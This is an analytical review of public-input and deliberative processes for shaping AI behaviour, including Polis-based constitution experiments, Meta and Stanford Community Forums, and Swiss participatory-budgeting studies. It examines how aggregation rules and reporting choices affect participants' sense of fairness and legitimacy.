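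The Case Law team asked participants to judge specific cases instead of general rules. In a demonstration OpenAI recorded in 2023, participants saw a request to an AI assistant and sorted several kinds of response by how desirable they were. They could also rewrite the case, for example by changing a detail that experts considered important. The team left the final decision method open, and a community could use these judgments directly or ask a representative group to reach a consensus. Participants therefore had no single aggregation rule to rate, and the team presented no fairness ratings.

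Deliberation at Scale matched people for online conversations. OpenAI reports that taking part made them more likely to think the public could help guide AI, as it did in Collective Dialogues. The team also found that participants were interested in using AI to improve democracy but cautious about giving AI systems and their developers too much influence. OpenAI's summary doesn't include ratings of how fairly the team combined their input.

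Two other teams worked on problems that arise before any vote. Rappler, a Philippine news organization, held discussions online and in person, but speech recognition software had trouble with languages such as Tagalog and Hiligaynon. Errors in transcribing what people say can distort the result even if the rule for combining their input is fair. Ubuntu-AI built a platform to pay African artists and designers for contributing to machine learning about their work. OpenAI reports no fairness ratings for either project.

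*Recursive Public* (Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues, 2023) collected the most detailed voting data of these projects, using Polis with an international group, a youth group and a group in Taiwan. It defined firm consensus as at least 70% agreement. In the international group's discussion of priorities for AI governance, 307 of 389 statements reached that level. On whether AI should give different answers in different cultures, only two of 51 statements reached it in the youth group, compared with 43 of 75 in Taiwan.

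The definition of consensus was the same each time, so the difference must come from the question and the participants. Devine and colleagues say that people who agree on broad questions can disagree when they consider narrower decisions.

In the international group, a statement counted as an area of agreement if at least 75% of voters gave the same answer, and 250 of the 389 statements met that threshold. But only six people had to vote on a statement, so five of them could establish a "consensus" for or against it.

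The team's results are votes and summaries rather than participants' ratings of the process, but one of the summaries shows why such ratings could be misleading. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, sorted 54 of the youth group's statements into themes:

| Theme | Statements | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI should follow universal principles | 25 | 281 | 86 |
| AI should adapt to local context | 17 | 255 | 104 |
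| AI should be carefully regulated | 12 | 186 | 13 |

These figures can't be complete totals of the votes, because all the themes together have 203 disagreements, fewer than the 207 for a single statement that ChatGPT should give different answers on women's rights depending on the country. Adapting to local context looks fairly popular in the table, with 71% agreement, but participants strongly rejected some specific proposals for doing so.

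Devine and colleagues found that this summary aligned strongly with their own analysis, which described participants as split roughly in half. The two may agree on the general conclusion, but a participant who saw only the AI's table could not have noticed the problem with the numbers. The team recommends sending summaries back to participants to check their accuracy, and explaining how the AI produced them. Participants would also need the vote counts for individual statements to check a table like this one.

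## What did participants in the industry forums evaluate?

Participants in the forums that Meta and other companies ran with Stanford University rated the discussions, the briefing materials, the expert sessions and the online platform, and most of them liked the event. Stanford's detailed reports on two of these forums list no question about how the organizers combined people's answers or what the companies would do with them.

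All of the forums use Deliberative Polling, the before-and-after survey method that James Fishkin, now at Stanford, developed in the late 1980s. An ordinary poll records people's first reactions, often to questions they have never thought about, whereas the second survey in a deliberative poll estimates what the public would think if it had looked into the subject.

Meta held Community Forums on generative AI in October 2023 and October 2024, and one on AI wearables, such as smart glasses, in November 2025. That same month, it joined Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash in the first Industry-Wide Forum, where 503 people in the United States and India gave their views on AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks for a user.

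### From the survey panel to the discussion group

For the 2023 forum, the polling firm YouGov surveyed 4,082 people in the United States and asked whether they wanted to take part in a series of online discussions. As Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024) report in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, 1,357 were interested. The organizers invited 968 of them and put the other 389 in a control group that only filled in the surveys. Of those invited, 393 took part. *Beyond Polarization* (2026), a study of data from this forum and others on the same platform, reports that the organizers assigned people to the two groups at random and paid participants.

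Across the four countries, about 9% of the people YouGov surveyed took part in the forum. YouGov weighted their answers to match each country's population, and Chang and colleagues say the results therefore apply to the general public. Weighting can correct for having too many graduates or too few young people, but not fully for having too many people who are interested in spending a weekend discussing chatbots. Those people are probably also more likely to enjoy the event.

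Before the discussions, participants received a 50-page information pack about chatbots and the topics on the agenda. The organizers presented each proposal with arguments for and against it, and an advisory committee checked the materials. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, the outside reviewers for the Industry-Wide Forum included the Collective Intelligence Project, which had co-organized Anthropic's constitution experiment. Participants in the wearables forum could also question a chatbot that answered only from the briefing materials, and 56.5% did.

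Participants then joined small-group video calls moderated by software, which managed the queue of speakers, limited each turn to 45 seconds, prompted quiet people to speak and stepped in if someone was uncivil. An observer from Democracy Technologies, a publication that Meta's organizers invited to the 2023 forum, saw groups of 8 to 12 people spend a lot of time in silence because many speakers didn't realize they could give up the rest of their 45 seconds. Some participants kept their cameras off and contributed nothing while the observer was watching.

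Each group also drafted questions for a panel of experts and voted on which ones to ask, which was the closest participants came to picking a winner by vote.

After the last session, everyone took the survey again, including the control group. The organizers could then estimate how much the forum itself had changed people's opinions:

effect = (participants after − participants before) − (control after − control before)

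In an invented example, participants' average rating of a proposal rises from 6.0 to 7.0, while the control group's rises from 6.0 to 6.3. The forum's estimated effect is the difference between the two increases, 0.7, because some of the change would have happened without the forum. Using a control group is a stronger design than most of the OpenAI-funded projects had, but it can't show whether participants thought the organizers had treated their answers fairly.

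### How ratings become a finding

The 2023 agenda had 38 proposals, and participants rated many of them on a scale from 0 to 10. Stanford's main result for each of these is a weighted average, calculated separately for every country:

average = Σ *w*ᵢ*r*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ,

where *r*ᵢ is a participant's rating and *w*ᵢ is the weight YouGov gave that participant. The tables list the average before and after the discussions, the change, and the shares of participants who were opposed, in the middle, in favor or unsure.

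Weighting answers to match the population is also an aggregation rule, though a less noticeable one than PageRank or quadratic voting. Like them, it counts some people more than others. If women make up half of the population but only 40% of the participants, each woman's answer counts 1.25 times and each man's about 0.83 times. This gives a better estimate of public opinion, but participants in the Inclusive.AI experiments reacted strongly to unequal voting power. Forum participants might accept the weights more readily, because weights correct for who took part and don't give a select group more power. None of the listed evaluation questions tested this.

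Participants could support several proposals at once, including competing ones, so the averages don't identify a winner, and no proposal became a rule because of its score. Chang and colleagues also treat the four countries as separate deliberations, so they did not have to decide how to weight Brazilian answers relative to German ones.

One proposal was that chatbots should use people's past conversations to offer the best experience "if the user is informed." The table shows its results in both surveys.

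| Country | Average before | Average after | In favor before | In favor after | Opposed before | Opposed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 7.88 | 7.76 | 78.0% | 77.6% | 8.0% | 10.0% |
| Germany | 7.35 | 7.10 | 77.0% | 74.4% | 9.3% | 13.7% |
| Spain | 7.17 | 7.67 | 73.1% | 84.4% | 12.0% | 5.0% |
| United States | 6.87 | 6.96 | 67.2% | 74.5% | 13.0% | 14.3% |

In the United States, the average rose by only 0.09, which is not statistically significant, while the share in favor rose by 7.3 percentage points. Fewer people were unsure or in the middle after the discussions. Most of that drop was matched by a rise in support, though opposition also grew slightly. Someone summarizing the US result could truthfully write either that opinion had barely moved or that support had clearly grown.

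Chang and colleagues reported that a majority in every country supported the proposal, and that slightly more people supported a version in which users could also see and delete their chat history. In the second survey, between 78.0% and 87.8% supported that version. Between 24.7% and 37.9% supported a third version, in which the chatbot would use past conversations without informing anyone.

Meta's page *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI* described the finding more strongly, as "an overwhelming consensus" that chatbots should use past conversations as long as users are made aware. The page kept the condition that mattered most to participants and mentioned their preference for user controls. But about one in seven Americans and Germans opposed the proposal even with that condition. In Anthropic's experiment, a statement with equal support in both opinion groups needed about 85% support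 to enter the constitution, and Meta's proposal fell short of 85% in all four countries. "Consensus" has no standard definition, so each organizer can decide when to use the word.

### What the evaluation questions covered

The organizers also asked participants about the event. The published results vary a lot in detail.

| Forum | Participants | What they evaluated | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
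| Generative AI, 2023 | 1,545 in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States | Value of the small groups, briefing materials, expert sessions and whole event | Average of 8 out of 10 or higher for the event in every country; small groups above 8 |
| Generative AI, 2024 | 887 in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey | The forum overall and exposure to other views | "Rated the forum highly"; no percentages in Stanford's summary |
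| AI wearables, 2025 | 319 in the United States | Value of the same four parts, plus statements about the platform and other participants | 87% found the event valuable; see below for the statements |
| Industry-Wide Forum, 2025 | 503 in the United States and India | Not stated in the announcement of results | None in the announcement or on Meta's page about the forum |

The 2024 entry comes from *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a summary by CDDRL, the Stanford center that houses the Deliberative Democracy Lab. The 2023 scores are averages on a ten-point scale, so we can't compare them directly with the 87% from the wearables forum.

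The wearables survey is the most useful, because it asked about fairness as well as value. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reports the following:

- Over 90% agreed that the platform gave everyone an opportunity to take part in the discussion.
- A majority agreed that the platform tried to make sure the group considered opposing arguments.
- A majority said they had learned a lot about people different from themselves.
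- 20% agreed that the platform "sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions."

The first of these is a strong result for equal opportunity to speak, but it doesn't show that everyone spoke or that they had equal influence on each other. Someone who was silent throughout, like the people with their cameras off in 2023, could agree that they'd had the chance to speak.

The 20%, about 60 of 319 people, is the closest thing to a complaint about procedure in these surveys, and it deserves more attention than it gets in the report. Some may have disliked the software's prompts to consider another argument, which the designers intended as a safeguard for balance. Others may have suspected that a forum organized by a company that sells AI glasses was trying to win them over.

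Participants left with a better opinion of AI. In the wearables forum, the share who thought AI had a positive impact on their lives rose from 38.2% to 47.2%, and this share also rose in every country in the 2023 and 2024 forums. Participants could easily have changed their minds because they learned more about the technology or tried it out. But Meta says it develops the educational materials with Stanford and other outside experts, so a skeptical participant would have some reason to wonder how the materials affected people's opinions.

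None of the listed questions covered whether averaging was a fair way to combine the group's views, whether participants accepted the weighting, or whether they expected the companies to act on the results. The 2023 forum may be an exception. Chang and colleagues mention a chart of ratings for "various aspects of the event and Meta," but they don't list the questions about Meta. Even if one of them concerned Meta's response, the chart combines the ratings into a range for each country, so readers can't tell how participants answered that question.

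In the wearables forum, only 23.9% of participants thought companies should decide how people can use AI glasses in public, and 63.2% were opposed. They were judging rules for the glasses, so we can't infer from their answers who they thought should interpret the forum's results. But the same group gave the event excellent ratings, so people can approve of a company's forum without wanting companies to make the decisions.

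The Industry-Wide Forum had more ambitious aims. Beforehand, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* predicted that it would improve "product market fit" by showing companies what users want, and would "help build trust and legitimacy with users." Afterwards, Fishkin said that involving the public was building trust. The published findings can't confirm this because they cover participants' views of AI agents. Participants liked agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about using them for medical and financial ones, though they were more open to this if users had to approve the final action. They also preferred agents that ask about a user's cultural norms to agents that guess.

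The wearables ratings may give some idea of how the Industry-Wide participants felt, since Stanford used the same method and platform in the same month. But they come from a different forum, which involved only one company and has no published results from India.

### What people said about taking part

The Behavioural Insights Team, a company that applies behavioral research, analyzed a sample of the 2023 discussions, partly to find out how participants saw the process. Participants generally thought the forum was an effective way to raise awareness of the ethical questions around generative AI, and they credited their good experience to the quality of the discussions and the experts. A participant from Brazil said, "I'd never stopped much before to think about the topic," and reported having reflected and learned a lot.

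These comments help explain the high ratings. Participants enjoyed learning and thinking about something new, which is a good reason to call the weekend valuable. That enjoyment had little to do with how the organizers calculated the results, which participants hadn't yet seen.

Toward the end of the forum, participants also urged technology companies to keep holding such events and to promote transparency. Asking for more events is a form of approval, because people rarely want more of a process they consider a sham. The request for transparency could mean that they wanted to know what would happen to their answers, or just that they wanted companies to be more open about AI.

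The Behavioural Insights Team helped design and deliver the forum, and its article ends with an offer to help other organizations run similar ones, so it was not an independent evaluator. The comments also come from group discussions, where people may be more polite than in an anonymous survey.

Democracy Technologies, which had less at stake, gives a more mixed account. In the few rooms its reporter visited, participants were largely enthusiastic, but some were confused about why Meta was consulting them and what it would do with the results. Meta had not agreed in advance to any specific follow-up. This confusion makes the missing survey question more of a problem, because participants who didn't know what the results were for could say whether they had enjoyed the discussion, but not whether the company would treat their views fairly.

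Stanford and Meta later responded to criticism of this kind. In Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*, they promised to publish more about how Meta uses the results and to hold calls with past participants, going back to 2022. Those calls would be a good opportunity to ask participants what they think of how their ratings were turned into findings.

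### No losers, and no decision

There is a good case for reporting only averages. In Anthropic's experiment, a participant's statement could miss the cut-off and be left out of the constitution, whereas a deliberative poll has no final list and so eliminates nobody's view. People who dislike a popular proposal can see their opposition reported alongside the exact size of the majority. Organizers can report a disagreement without claiming to have settled it, and companies can return to the numbers when the technology changes.

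The averages alone would not show dissent, though. After the wearables discussions, 46.0% of participants favored the proposal that AI glasses should work out what to record but ask permission first, 32.9% opposed it, and only 16.7% were in the middle. The average rating was 5.6, which looks like mild approval from an undecided group. Readers can see the split because Stanford also published the shares, and a company that quoted only the average would hide it.

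The drawback is that someone still has to choose what to build, and some people won't get what they wanted. Meta says it receives the survey results and the main themes from the discussions, then works with teams across the company to inform product and policy decisions. Its description includes no rule for weighing one finding against another. In effect, the last step in combining the input happens inside the company, where participants can't see it.

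The 2023 forum shows how much this can matter. Participants chose how often a chatbot should tell users that they are talking to a bot. After the discussions, American opinion looked like this:

| How often should the chatbot say it is a bot? | US participants |
|---|---|
| With every response | 19% |
| Periodically | 37% |
| Once, when the user registers | 39% |
| Never | 3% |
| Don't know | 2% |

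Stanford's summary accurately noted that telling users at registration had the most support and that no option had a majority, but this leaves the choice open. A company could tell users once, because that was the most popular answer, or have the chatbot remind them periodically, because 56% wanted reminders at least that often. The company could claim to follow the public either way, and it might reasonably prefer the policy that interrupts its users less.

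The discussions and the surveys can also suggest different chatbot designs for the same country. The Behavioural Insights Team described Brazil as an outlier whose participants stressed that local perspectives were critical. One survey result fits this description, since 69% of Brazilians wanted chatbots to use sources from the user's national organizations, more than in any other country. But 62.4% also wanted chatbots to draw on the perspectives of international organizations even when these conflicted with local or national ones, about the same share as in Germany and higher than in Spain or the United States.

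The overall message of a forum depends on who writes it up. CDDRL's summary of the 2024 forum begins with participants' wish for transparency, consent, security and privacy. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* reports as its main result that the public in these countries "supports a vision for personalized AI," with limits on how it should work. The two descriptions are compatible, since Meta also lists transparency and user controls as conditions. Meta's wording is even stricter on one point. Stanford wrote that people supported agents remembering their conversations "especially if" those protections were in place, while Meta wrote "as long as." But a participant who cared mainly about privacy would probably feel better represented by the CDDRL version.

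The companies also helped decide what people could rate. In 2023, Meta's generative AI and governance teams chose the discussion topics with Stanford. Participants could raise other ideas in their groups, but unlike Polis users, they couldn't add a proposal for everyone else to vote on.

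## Could participants tell which rule was used, and would another have changed the result?

Most participants had little chance to notice the rule used to combine their input. In the collective constitution experiment, a simple vote count would probably also have picked many of the same statements. For both reasons, the rule is unlikely to have affected how legitimate participants thought the process was. But when people in an experiment on city budgets saw the results of two rules side by side, they rated one clearly fairer than the other.

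### What participants knew when they gave their ratings

Participants can notice a rule if the organizers explain it or if they see a result that another rule would have changed. The table shows what participants knew, according to the published accounts.

| Process | What participants knew about the rule | What they had seen when they rated the process |
|---|---|---|
| Collective constitution | Their votes would help produce rules for a chatbot; no reported explanation of the score | No survey reported |
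| Moral graph | They judged pairs of values; choosing a winner took a further formula | Their own value and two of its neighbors |
| Inclusive.AI | They divided tokens, and at least some understood the square root | Their own ballot; some probably rated it before the final result |
| Collective Dialogues | A general account of finding points of consensus | In the last round, the complete policy |
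| Generative Social Choice | Background on chatbots; no reported explanation of equal-sized groups | Five finished statements based on other people's input |
| OpenAI's 2025 exercise | They ranked answers; staff and a model worked out the proposals later | No survey reported |
| Company forums | No reported explanation of the averages or weights | The event, but not the results |

Inclusive.AI participants had the most direct experience of the rule, but each used only one. None of these organizers reported showing participants the results of two rules applied to the same votes, so a high rating doesn't mean that people preferred the rule to an alternative. Similar ratings for two rules could mean that people found them equally fair or that they never noticed the difference.

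Participants in the collective constitution experiment could have looked up some of the results later, since Huang and colleagues' blog post linked to the raw Polis report and the finished constitution. Contacting participants directly would have been harder, because the organizers collected no names and identified people only by a random ID. The survey company that recruited them could perhaps have invited them back.

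Showing people less can also make a result look fairer. In *The Fairness Fair*, Hosseini (2024) reviews research on dividing goods among several people, including a method that prevents envy by hiding a few of the items others received. In an experiment, people judged these divisions fairer than ones that met a common standard, under which any envy would disappear if the envied person had one item fewer. Hosseini cautions that such studies used specific and highly stylized cases. Still, participants saw only a small part of the moral graph, which may similarly have raised its ratings.

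### When do majority and bridging rules agree?

The polarization index roughly indicates how often different rules would have produced the same result in the collective constitution experiment. At the median index of 0.25, 87.5% of voters are on the same side if nobody passes.

However, the more popular side can be "disagree." Huang and colleagues list "AI should be an ordained minister" among the statements with low overall agreement. If nearly everyone voted against it, its index would be close to zero, just as it would be if nearly everyone supported it. The rules don't conflict here, because any sensible rule would leave the statement out.

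Passes complicate the index more. If everyone passes on a statement, agreement and disagreement are both zero, so the index is 1, its most polarized value. To correct for this, Huang and colleagues multiplied the index by the share of votes that were not passes, which lowered the median from 0.25 to 0.23. The ratio of the two medians suggests that around 8% of votes on a typical statement were passes, although the medians may belong to different statements. With an index of 0.25 and 8% passes, a popular statement has

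agreement = (2 − 0.25 − 0.08)/2 = 83.5%

and 8.5% disagreement.

With two opinion groups, group-aware consensus can be written as

GAC = *m*² − (Δ/2)²,

where *m* is the average of the two groups' agreement and Δ is the gap between them. Because the gap is halved and then squared, a modest gap hardly affects the score. The table compares two invented statements, assuming that the groups are the same size.

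| | First group | Second group | Overall support | GAC | Lowest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 98% | 72% | 85% | 0.706 | 72% |
| Statement B | 84% | 84% | 84% | 0.706 | 84% |

A leads B by one point under a majority count, and the two tie under group-aware consensus. B leads by 12 points under the lowest-group score used in Collective Dialogues. So when the groups are about equal in size, group-aware consensus can be closer to a majority count than to another bridging rule.

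The groups' sizes matter a great deal, though. Suppose 87.5% of all voters agree with a statement and nobody passes. If both groups agree at the same rate, the score is 0.77 whatever their sizes, which is above the constitution's cut-off of 0.723. The next table instead assumes that every opponent belongs to the smaller group.

| Smaller group's share of voters | Agreement in the smaller group | GAC | Meets the cut-off? |
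|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 0.75 | Yes |
| 40% | 69% | 0.69 | No |
| 30% | 58% | 0.58 | No |
| 20% | 38% | 0.38 | No |

A statement this popular is always included if the groups are equal in size, even if all the opposition comes from one group, but the same overall support can give it a very low score if the second group is small. The median polarization index therefore makes it likely that the rules agreed, but it doesn't show how often.

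The answer also depends on what "majority rule" means. Half of the statements scored 0.70 or higher, which requires majority support in both groups. Adopting every statement with majority support would therefore have produced a much longer constitution, and many of the additions would have been popular with both groups. For a fair comparison, the organizers would have to rank the statements by total agreement and stop at the same number of ideas, 95.

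Descriptions of the method can overstate how divided participants were. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Community Models*, a later framework for groups that want to write their own AI constitutions, contrasts group-aware consensus with a majority rule under which 51% of people overrule the other 49%. The contrast explains well why someone might want a bridging rule, but a statement with that split has a polarization index of 0.98, which is far more divided than the typical vote in the original experiment.

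### Which statements would the rules treat differently?

The statements most likely to have fared differently under another rule are those that a large group supports and a smaller one rejects. Huang and colleagues list statements that failed because of low overall agreement separately from those that failed because the opinion groups disagreed. The first list includes "AI should not give advice," "AI should have emotion" and a statement against training AI on the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion. A majority count would probably have rejected these too. The second list contains the two statements about whether the common good or individual liberty should come first. A majority count might have admitted one of them, and a constitution that ranked either value above the other would have looked noticeably different to participants.

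Rules can also give different results for statements that many people pass on. Suppose that in both groups 84% agree with one statement and the other 16% pass, while 86% agree with a second statement and 14% disagree. The first scores 0.706 and misses the cut-off even though nobody disagrees with it, while the second scores 0.740 and is included. A rule that subtracted disagreements from agreements would rank the first statement higher. Huang and colleagues did not analyze which statements drew the most passes, but they point out that others can do so with the published data.

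Finally, another rule would move some statements on or off the list because they scored close to the cut-off, which was near the median. Small differences in how a rule treats passes or gaps could be enough to move them. Most of these changes would probably be hard to notice, since many statements expressed similar ideas about honesty, kindness or avoiding harm.

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the selection under other rules, though Huang and colleagues suggest testing how sensitive the results are to such choices. A researcher could rank the cleaned statements by total agreement, lowest-group agreement and group-aware consensus, take the same number of ideas from each ranking, and count how often the selections differed for this set of votes. The researcher would also have to show people the lists to find out whether the differences mattered to them.

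Even a different constitution might not make a model seem different in ordinary use. The public constitution and Anthropic's own shared only about half of their concepts, a much bigger difference than changing the aggregation rule would probably make. Yet raters who compared models trained on the two found them about equally helpful. Their Elo ratings, which are calculated from wins and losses, were 6 and 8 for helpfulness, a difference well within the margin of error. For harmlessness, the model trained on Anthropic's constitution scored 22 points higher, which means winning about 53% of comparisons.

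The models did differ on specific questions. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing had been faked, the public model explained why it was real, while the other model said it had no view on controversial claims. A participant who asked such a question could therefore notice the effect of a principle, but could not tell which aggregation rule had led to its inclusion.

### What happened when people saw two results

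Rules matter more when people want different things. Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) write in *Upgrading Democracies with Fairer Voting Methods* that voting outcomes can be as sensitive to the rules as to people's choices. Much of the evidence on how people judge such differences comes from participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on which local projects their city should fund.

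In March 2023, Yang, Hausladen and colleagues asked 180 university students in Zurich to vote on how to spend a fictional budget of 60,000 Swiss francs (*Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens*, 2023). The students used six kinds of ballot to vote on 24 projects, such as bike lanes, festivals and gardens, spread evenly over four districts and three topics. They could earn up to 20 francs extra, depending on how much money went to projects they had chosen.

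They then saw two possible outcomes, labeled A and B. Outcome A came from the greedy rule, which most cities use. It funds the project with the most votes, then the next, skipping any that the remaining money can't cover. Outcome B came from the Method of Equal Shares, which gives each voter an equal part of the budget to spend only on projects they support.

In an invented example, ten voters share 100 francs. Six live in the north and support three northern projects that cost 30 francs each. The other four live in the south and support one southern project that costs 40.

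- The greedy rule funds all three northern projects, since each has six votes. That leaves 10 francs, which isn't enough for the southern project.
- Under equal shares, each voter has 10 francs. The six northerners spend all their money on two projects, paying 5 francs each for both. The four southerners can pool their 40 francs and fund theirs.

More generally, a project with cost *c* is affordable at rate *q* if

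*c* = Σ min(*q* × *u*ᵢ, *b*ᵢ),

where *u*ᵢ is the value that voter *i*'s ballot gives the project and *b*ᵢ is what remains of that voter's share. The rule funds the project with the lowest *q*, charges its supporters, and repeats until they can't afford anything else. If this leaves part of the budget unspent, it starts again with slightly larger shares.

Yang and colleagues calculated both outcomes from the votes of 200 simulated people, not from the students' own votes. Some students saw the outcomes from random votes, and even these were easy to tell apart. The greedy rule funded nine projects and equal shares funded 11, with seven in common, and the greedy rule gave the eastern district nothing. Other students saw the outcomes from polarized votes, where each simulated person favored one district and one topic, and these differed more.

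Before any explanation, students rated the fairness of the greedy outcome 2.99 out of 5 on average and the equal shares outcome 3.61. After the explanation, the averages were 2.97 and 3.93. The gaps between the two outcomes were about 0.65 and 1.03 times the average standard deviation of the ratings, both large for a survey question.

Each student got one of three explanations. One described how the rules work, another showed how many simulated voters got what they wanted, and the third showed how the money was divided among districts and topics. The table gives average fairness on a scale from −2 to 2.

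| Explanation | Greedy rule, before and after | Equal shares, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| How the rules work | 0.11 → 0.16 | 0.54 → 1.03 |
| What individual voters got | Slightly negative → slightly positive | 0.63 → 0.80 |
| What districts and topics got | Near zero → −0.31 | 0.64 → 0.97 |

Among students who read how the rules work, the fairness rating for equal shares rose by about half a point, even though only 49% said they understood it well, compared with 87% for the greedy rule. They may have been reacting more to the idea of giving every voter the same budget than to the details of the procedure. The greedy rule's rating fell clearly only when students saw how it had divided the money among districts and topics.

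Every student received some explanation, so part of the change could have come from answering the same question twice. But students already preferred equal shares in their first ratings, when they had seen only the results.

Students also seem to have looked beyond their own interests. They thought the greedy outcome was somewhat fairer if it funded more of the projects they had chosen (a correlation of 0.21), but for equal shares the correlation was close to zero (0.02). This suggests that a proportional result can seem fair even to people who gained little from it, although the outcomes were hypothetical and nobody lost a project.

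### Did polarization make the rule matter more?

Yang and colleagues do not report separate ratings for the random and polarized versions, so their experiment can't answer this question. The polarization was also fairly mild. On average, each simulated voter gave about 35% of their points to two favorite projects and spread the rest over the other 22.

A second Swiss experiment offers some evidence, but about ballots. Hausladen (2021), in *The Impact of Consensus-Orientation on Legitimacy Ratings*, registered a plan to have people vote by several methods in two contexts and rate how legitimate each method was. The experiment took place online that July with 120 participants, whose average age was 25. They voted on colors and on four questions about COVID-19 policy, using four kinds of ballot:

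- choosing one option
- approving, rejecting or staying neutral on each option
- giving each option from 0 to 4 points
- ranking as many options as they liked.

For each method, participants rated from 0 to 4 whether they would comply with the result and accept it as fair. The median rating was 3 for all four methods when the topic was colors. When the topic was COVID-19, the median fell to 1 for choosing one option and stayed at 3 for the other methods. The drop was very unlikely to be due to chance (P < 0.001). Ratings for giving points rose slightly (P = 0.043).

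People seem to want to say more when a decision is political and divisive. The COVID-19 question with the least divided answers was also the one whose outcome depended least on the ballot. But participants rated each method once for colors and once for COVID-19, not after every question, and the two topics differ in seriousness as well as polarization. The ballots also came in the same order every time, from simplest to most complex.

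Among people who kept the same favorite on every ballot, choosing one option had a median of 1 and giving points had a median of 4, compared with 2 and 3 for everyone else. People with settled opinions may see a detailed ballot as an opportunity, while those who are unsure may find it a burden. Many people have probably never considered how a chatbot should handle a difficult request.

The plan also included a second set of ratings after participants had seen the outcome, but the published results don't show how winning or losing affected their views. The results cover what people thought of a way of voting, so they are better evidence about Polis's agree, disagree and pass buttons, which resemble the second ballot, than about group-aware consensus.

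### What carries over from a city budget?

The preference for spreading benefits could carry over to public-input processes with limited space. The 95-idea limit worked somewhat like a budget, because including one statement could push out another. If one group had filled most of the list with its own priorities, the other participants might have reacted as the students did to a district with no projects. An organizer could adapt equal shares to a constitution by giving each participant an equal claim on the available places. The five-statement list in Generative Social Choice follows a similar principle.

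Two principles can conflict in a single answer, whereas a city can build both a garden in one district and a bike lane in another. If a constitution includes one principle from people who value free speech above all and another from people who want offensive content removed, the model still has to respond in some way when a user asks for an offensive joke. A proportional list of principles would represent both groups without settling their disagreement, and people might stop seeing it as fair once they saw the model's answers.

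The losers are also harder to identify. Residents of the eastern district can check whether they got a project, and they know roughly what it would have been worth to them. A person whose principle missed the cut-off may never use the model in a situation where the principle would have mattered. Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure whether a model follows its constitution, so even people whose principles were included could not easily confirm that the model followed them.

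Hosseini argues that fairness judgments can depend on whether people have a stake in the outcome or are bystanders. The Zurich students had both roles, since they were paid according to their own vote but rated outcomes based on simulated votes. Participants in AI processes may feel more like bystanders, especially if they don't expect to use the model. They might then care less about their own losses and more about whether the result seems reasonable for everyone. None of the AI processes tested this.

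Questions about a rule may also capture participants' views of the rest of the process. *Exploring legitimacy in a municipal budget decision in Switzerland* (Fricker, Wellings and Zai, 2024) used four Swiss studies to examine how citizens judge who has a say, how the procedure works and what it produces. In routine decisions with traditional voting, people considered these aspects of legitimacy together. If participants in AI processes do the same, a question about whether the voting method was fair will partly measure whether they liked the result.

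The Swiss city of Aarau was more open about its rule. In 2023, it used equal shares to divide 50,000 francs among city projects, and about 1,800 residents voted. The city's website explained the rule before the vote and afterwards showed how the money was distributed among districts. According to Yang and colleagues, equal shares funded 17 projects, while the greedy rule would have funded seven. Residents who knew both numbers could see how the choice of rule had changed the result, but none of the AI processes let participants make such a comparison.

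## What did participants care about besides the rule?

Participants cared whether they could see how a decision was made and whether anyone would act on it. The best evidence on the first point is an experiment about workplace policy in which the decision rule never changed. There is less evidence on the second, mostly comments from people who doubted that a company would change its model because of their vote.

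### An experiment in which everyone lost

Political scientists call the losing side's willingness to accept a decision as legitimate "losers' consent." It is a harder test of any procedure than the winners' approval, because people who get what they want have little reason to question the procedure. Losers' consent was seldom tested in the public-input processes for AI behavior, because most participants either liked the result or rated the process before seeing one.

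Fulay and colleagues put all 181 of their participants on the losing side. They recruited US crowdworkers, aiming for a balance of liberals, moderates and conservatives, and asked them to vote on three proposals:

- raising the federal minimum wage to $30 an hour
- using race and gender in hiring decisions to combat inequality
- strongly prioritizing domestic applicants over foreign ones.

After each vote, a page showed the participant a simulated decision. It was always the opposite of what the participant wanted, and the explanation was that the majority had voted for it.

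The experiment had a two-by-two design. About half of the participants had earlier done a 45-minute spoken interview with an AI about their lives, their work and their opinions on the three topics. Separately, about half explored a visualization of other people's views before learning the decision. The four groups had 42 to 48 people each, and one group got both the interview and the visualization while another got neither.

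Each avatar in the visualization represented an interviewee. Avatars were placed farther to the right the more strongly an AI model predicted the interviewee would support the proposal, and a dashed line marked the average. Participants had to open three profiles, one each with low, medium and high predicted support, and could listen to recordings of the interviewees describing their experiences. On average, participants opened four profiles and listened for about six minutes.

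### Being heard did not produce trust

The table gives the estimated difference between each group and the people who got neither feature, in standard deviations.

| | Interview only | Visualization only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the process | 0.19 | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| Understanding of the decision | 0.19 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| Feeling heard | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| Willingness to comply | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.22 |

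The last column comes from adding the two separate effects and an interaction. For trust, the sum is

0.19 + 0.71 − 0.53 = 0.37.

The visualization therefore raised trust by 0.71 among people who had not given an interview, but by only 0.18 among people who had. Fulay and colleagues suggest that interviewees felt more invested in the process and were more disappointed by the unwelcome decision. Some interviewees also wondered whether anybody had looked at their profile. The size of the interaction between the interview and the visualization is very uncertain (90% confidence interval −0.95 to −0.11), so the interview may have canceled the visualization's benefit or barely reduced it.

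The interview raised agreement with the statement "I felt heard during this process" by two points, a large effect on what was probably a seven-point scale, but it had no clear effect on trust. The same could be true of the moral graph, which also began with an AI interview.

The visualization had no measurable effect on participants' support for the proposals, so a change of mind does not explain why they came to trust the process. Participants also saw others as more rational and respected them more, but the visualization did not make them more willing to talk to those people. One participant feared that a conversation would not end well.

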